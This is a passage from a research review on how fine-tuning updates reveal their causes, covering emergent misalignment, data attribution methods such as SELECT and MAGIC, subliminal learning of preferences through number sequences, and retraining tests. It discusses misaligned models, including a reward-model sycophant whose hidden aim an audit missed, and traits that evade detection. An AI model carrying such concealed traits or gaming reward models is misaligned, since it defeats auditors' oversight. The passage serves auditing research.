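A finished update contains the outcome of training but not the other changes training could have made. Removing a component v from the update shows that the misalignment depends on v, but not why the model learned v, since the result would be the same whatever the reason. Inoculation tests a possible reason by changing the training instructions while keeping the answers fixed. Training on the same flawed code leads to different behavior under different instructions, so the answers alone can't determine how broadly the model generalizes from them.

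Interventions during training can also block the broad solution to test whether the model learns a narrow one. In Nadaf's experiment, the model without access to the persona subspace stopped giving bad advice even on the subject it was training on, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the bad advice at all. Drake and Eberstadt got a more useful result with insecure code. By Nadaf's account, removing a persona direction throughout LoRA training lowered misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, and the model still learned the coding task. Removing a random direction left misalignment at 4.4 per cent. The model could therefore learn a mostly narrow solution, but training without the intervention did not produce it.

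The same team also fully fine-tuned a smaller model while steering its activations away from the persona direction, instead of removing the direction, and misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent. They think training overcompensated for the steering. Such an intervention changes the optimization problem, so the result doesn't always show what training was responding to without it.

Inoculation has a similar weakness, because an instruction simultaneously changes how surprising the answers are, what they imply about the assistant, and which context the model can associate them with. Comparing instructions that lower the loss equally but imply different intentions would separate the first two effects. The efficiency result needs a different test, because Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency but did not vary it. If pretraining makes the broad change efficient, different pretraining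 should change how efficient it is. Nadaf cites one study, by Tice and colleagues (2026), that compared four mixtures of pretraining data and found that narrow fine-tuning on bad advice caused emergent misalignment after all four.

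## What an update reveals about its data and causes

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have the training data, so they can change it. An auditor who has only the base and fine-tuned models must infer the data from the update, which doesn't always contain enough information to do this.

### Two examples that give the same update

Suppose a model predicts y as wx, where w is its only weight and starts at 0. The loss on an example is ½(y − wx)², so the gradient is −x(y − wx), which equals −xy at the start. One training step of size 0.5 therefore moves the weight to 0.5xy.

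| Training example | Gradient at w = 0 | w after one step | w after a second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | −2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x = 2, y = 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first example the output is double the input, and in the second it is half. The first training step moves the weight by exactly 1 in both cases. This update alone is not enough to determine which example produced it, so no method can always recover the training data from an update alone. The second step changes the weight differently in each example, so checkpoints saved during training can contain information that the final update lacks.

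The proof doesn't rule out a good guess. By Bayes' rule,

P(data | update) ∝ P(update | data) × P(data).

Either example would certainly produce this update, so seeing the update doesn't change their relative probability. If doubling examples were nine times as common as halving ones, an auditor who guessed "doubling" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Similarly, an auditor who finds "450" and "butter" in the baking model can reasonably guess that it learned from texts about baking, because people rarely train models on anything else that would have this effect.

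### Searching for texts that would reproduce the update

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, turned this kind of guess into an algorithm called SELECT. It searches a collection of public texts for ones that would push the base model's weights in the direction of the update:

1. For classification tasks, have the fine-tuned model label each public text, since training needs answers as well as inputs.
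2. Calculate the step g(x) that training on each text x would cause. To save computation, use only the last layer and compress the result.
3. Measure how well each step agrees with the update, using the product g(x) · ΔW.
4. Add texts one at a time so that their combined step points along ΔW.

The last step matters because the texts with the highest individual scores tend to resemble one another. A model trained on those texts sorted news articles into four subjects with 48.0 per cent accuracy, well below a model trained on randomly chosen texts. SELECT also repeats the calculation at points on a straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights, which it uses in place of the missing checkpoints.

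Morris and colleagues tested the method by training a new model on 1,000 selected texts. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Task | Random texts | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 subjects (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
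| Web documents, Llama-3.2-3B (perplexity) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

In the classification tasks, the fine-tuned model also labeled the random texts, so SELECT's advantage comes from its choice of texts. The evidence from web documents is weaker. Choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity, without using gradients, gave 2.76 on this model. On a smaller Llama model it gave 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's 2.61.

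The selected texts work as substitutes for the training data but hardly resemble it. In the news task, a measure of vocabulary shared with the true data was 85.0 per cent for SELECT's texts, only slightly above the 82.3 per cent for random texts. A measure of distance in meaning was 1.11 for random texts, 1.07 for SELECT's and about 0.69 for true ones. SELECT's results therefore support the claim that training on such texts would have a similar effect, but not that the developer used them. The results improved as Morris and colleagues mixed more of the true data into the public collection, so the method may be able to find training data that is already public.

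The auditor supplies prior knowledge by choosing which collection to select from, and this choice affects accuracy. On the news task, accuracy was 79.2 per cent with text selected from Wikipedia passages and 36.3 per cent with text selected from film reviews.

### Estimating what one example contributed

A developer who has the training data can ask which examples were responsible for a behaviour. Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They imagine giving one example z slightly less weight in training, and calculate how the loss on some test text q would respond. The test text might be "Bake the cake at 450°F". The standard formula, which Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Under the Influence*, is

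change in L(q) without z ∝ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and H⁻¹ converts the gradient into an estimate of how those weights, and so the update, would shift without the example. Multiplying by ∇L(q) converts this shift into a change in the loss on the test text. A large positive result means the model would predict the text worse without the example.

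The formula is reliable when the loss is shaped like a single bowl and training has reached the bottom. Neural networks rarely meet either condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore treats influence scores as the trained model's response to giving a training sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence.

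*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation by calculating the derivative through every step of the training run. The method fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, because otherwise two runs on the same data would produce different models for reasons unrelated to any example. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random sets of 1 per cent of the examples from the instruction data for Gemma-2B, retrained the model and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. The correlation was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96 with MAGIC and 0.25 with older methods.

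This accuracy requires a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each behaviour, which takes an amount of compute comparable to training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed by measuring combinations of behaviours and estimating the individual ones from them. The test of MAGIC was also relatively easy, because a random 1 per cent of the data has no common theme. Deleting every document that gives the false oven temperature would be a larger and more coordinated change, and adding up the estimated effects of single documents might not predict it as well.

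Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training examples with the highest influence scores are related to the behaviour. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For each test item that only the model with the full data got right, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence. For phrases like "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of these sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30 per cent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and 35 per cent for facts. An ordinary keyword search did better on reflexives, with all its top results relevant.

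A low figure doesn't always mean the method failed. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the sentences the method ranked highest for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. A model might well learn to prefer "Paris" as an answer partly from such sentences.

The retraining also showed that removing a fact is difficult. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then trained a model without any sentence that mentioned both parts of any of these facts, and without many of the sentences that mentioned only one part. It lost only 261 of the facts. The result comes from a single training run for each dataset, but it suggests that a model can often get a fact right without the sentences that most obviously teach it.

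All these methods score examples that someone already has. An auditor without the training data can apply them only to a collection of plausible texts, and so depends on prior knowledge, as SELECT does.

### A preference learned from numbers

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. The experiment works as follows:

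1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711".
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining sequences.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original team found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

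The rates depend heavily on how the student is trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares students trained on the same 25,800 sequences. A student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. Nief and colleagues had found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent with full fine-tuning, and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA. But when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. The effect became stronger when they penalised large weights or added more unique sequences, and full fine-tuning could produce it with far more data.

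Feng and colleagues suspect that all these conditions favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats is a simpler way to fit the numbers than memorising them. That would partly explain why training produced the broader change, but their evidence is only preliminary. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) used teachers whose preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt, and also found that transfer doesn't require LoRA.

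An auditor could easily miss the effect in conversation, because it can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt when they trained a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. With that prompt, 50.4 per cent of the student's answers about its favourite animal contained "wolf". Without a system prompt, 12.9 per cent did, close to the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. For students trained to prefer cats or eagles, applying the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect.

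Reading the training data would not help either, since it contains only numbers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined one such model, and reading the update did reveal its preference for cats. But the agent described the model as "Finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content", which was false of the data. The agent had naturally inferred that the behaviour came from its usual cause, training on text about cats.

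### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and a small update gives the teacher some trait. If the student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't point away from the teacher's update. It usually points slightly towards the update, so the student moves towards the trait even if the inputs are unrelated to it.

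The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's update Δ(teacher) changes the outputs by about JΔ(teacher). A student that takes a step of size η to reduce the gap moves by ηJᵀJΔ(teacher), and so

Δ(student) · Δ(teacher) = η ‖JΔ(teacher)‖² ≥ 0.

If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix J, and the product can be negative.

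The guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's update. The theorem also assumes that the teacher got its trait from an update, but in the cat experiment the trait came from a prompt.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens after the first training step, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on images of digits, but it classified 55 per cent of them correctly on average, compared with about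 10 per cent by chance.

The student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but 78 per cent of them had a small positive component in that direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from those steps, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. In this setting, the slight alignment therefore causes the student to learn to recognise digits.

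A shared starting model greatly strengthens the transfer but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the teacher and student had different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data, the share was 19 per cent and the median gain was 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between two different model families, Pythia and OLMo.

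To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also replaced each number with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived, and in OLMo models 5 to 36 per cent. Comparing the frequencies with those from an unbiased teacher could therefore reveal that such a dataset is unusual. But the frequencies alone would not show that the difference concerns cats, because the connection between those numbers and cats lies in the model.

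### Retraining as a test of cause

The direct way to test a claim about data is to remove the suspected documents and retrain. For the baking model, a sharper test would be to change "450" to "400" in every document that gives the oven temperature and retrain. If these documents cause the false answer, the retrained model should output 400°F, which it would be unlikely to do for any other reason. Before training, the researchers should write down this prediction and how often they expect the model to give that answer.

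Researchers also need several runs. In Kitkana and Arora's experiment, 100 runs with the same settings but different random seeds gave accuracies between 26 and 76 per cent, so a comparison of two single runs could show a large effect where there was none. If a model generated the training data, they should repeat the data generation too. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the number sequences affected the result much more than the training seed.

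Deleting data also leaves less to train on. Feng and colleagues found that more unique sequences strengthen the preference for cats, so removing any half of them might weaken it. Researchers can control for this by deleting the same number of other examples, or by replacing the suspected ones with harmless ones. Tang and colleagues used a version of the second approach when they trained control students on number sequences from a teacher without the preference.

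Researchers can locate the cause more precisely by changing a small part of the data. Nief and colleagues describe an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, who identified the few points in a number sequence where teachers with different preferences would produce different numbers. When the student was not trained on the numbers at those points, the preference did not transfer. The inoculation experiments on emergent misalignment used the same strategy, changing the instruction before each answer but keeping the answers fixed.

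If the behaviour remains when the suspected documents are left out, the result is harder to interpret. Those documents may have had no effect, or other documents may have taught the same thing, as seems to have happened with many of the Wikipedia facts. Adding the suspected documents to an otherwise clean dataset helps to distinguish these cases. If the model trained on that dataset shows the behaviour, the documents are sufficient to cause it, even if the original model would have learned it without them.

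Retraining can only test causes that someone has thought of. The introspection adapter reported some of the reward-model sycophant's habits but not its aim of pleasing reward models. A researcher who relied on its reports might delete the recipes with chocolate and keep the documents about reward models.

Even a clear result applies only to the base model and training method used. Feng and colleagues' number sequences caused the preference for cats only in combination with the training method, and a student model with different starting weights would probably have developed a much weaker preference.
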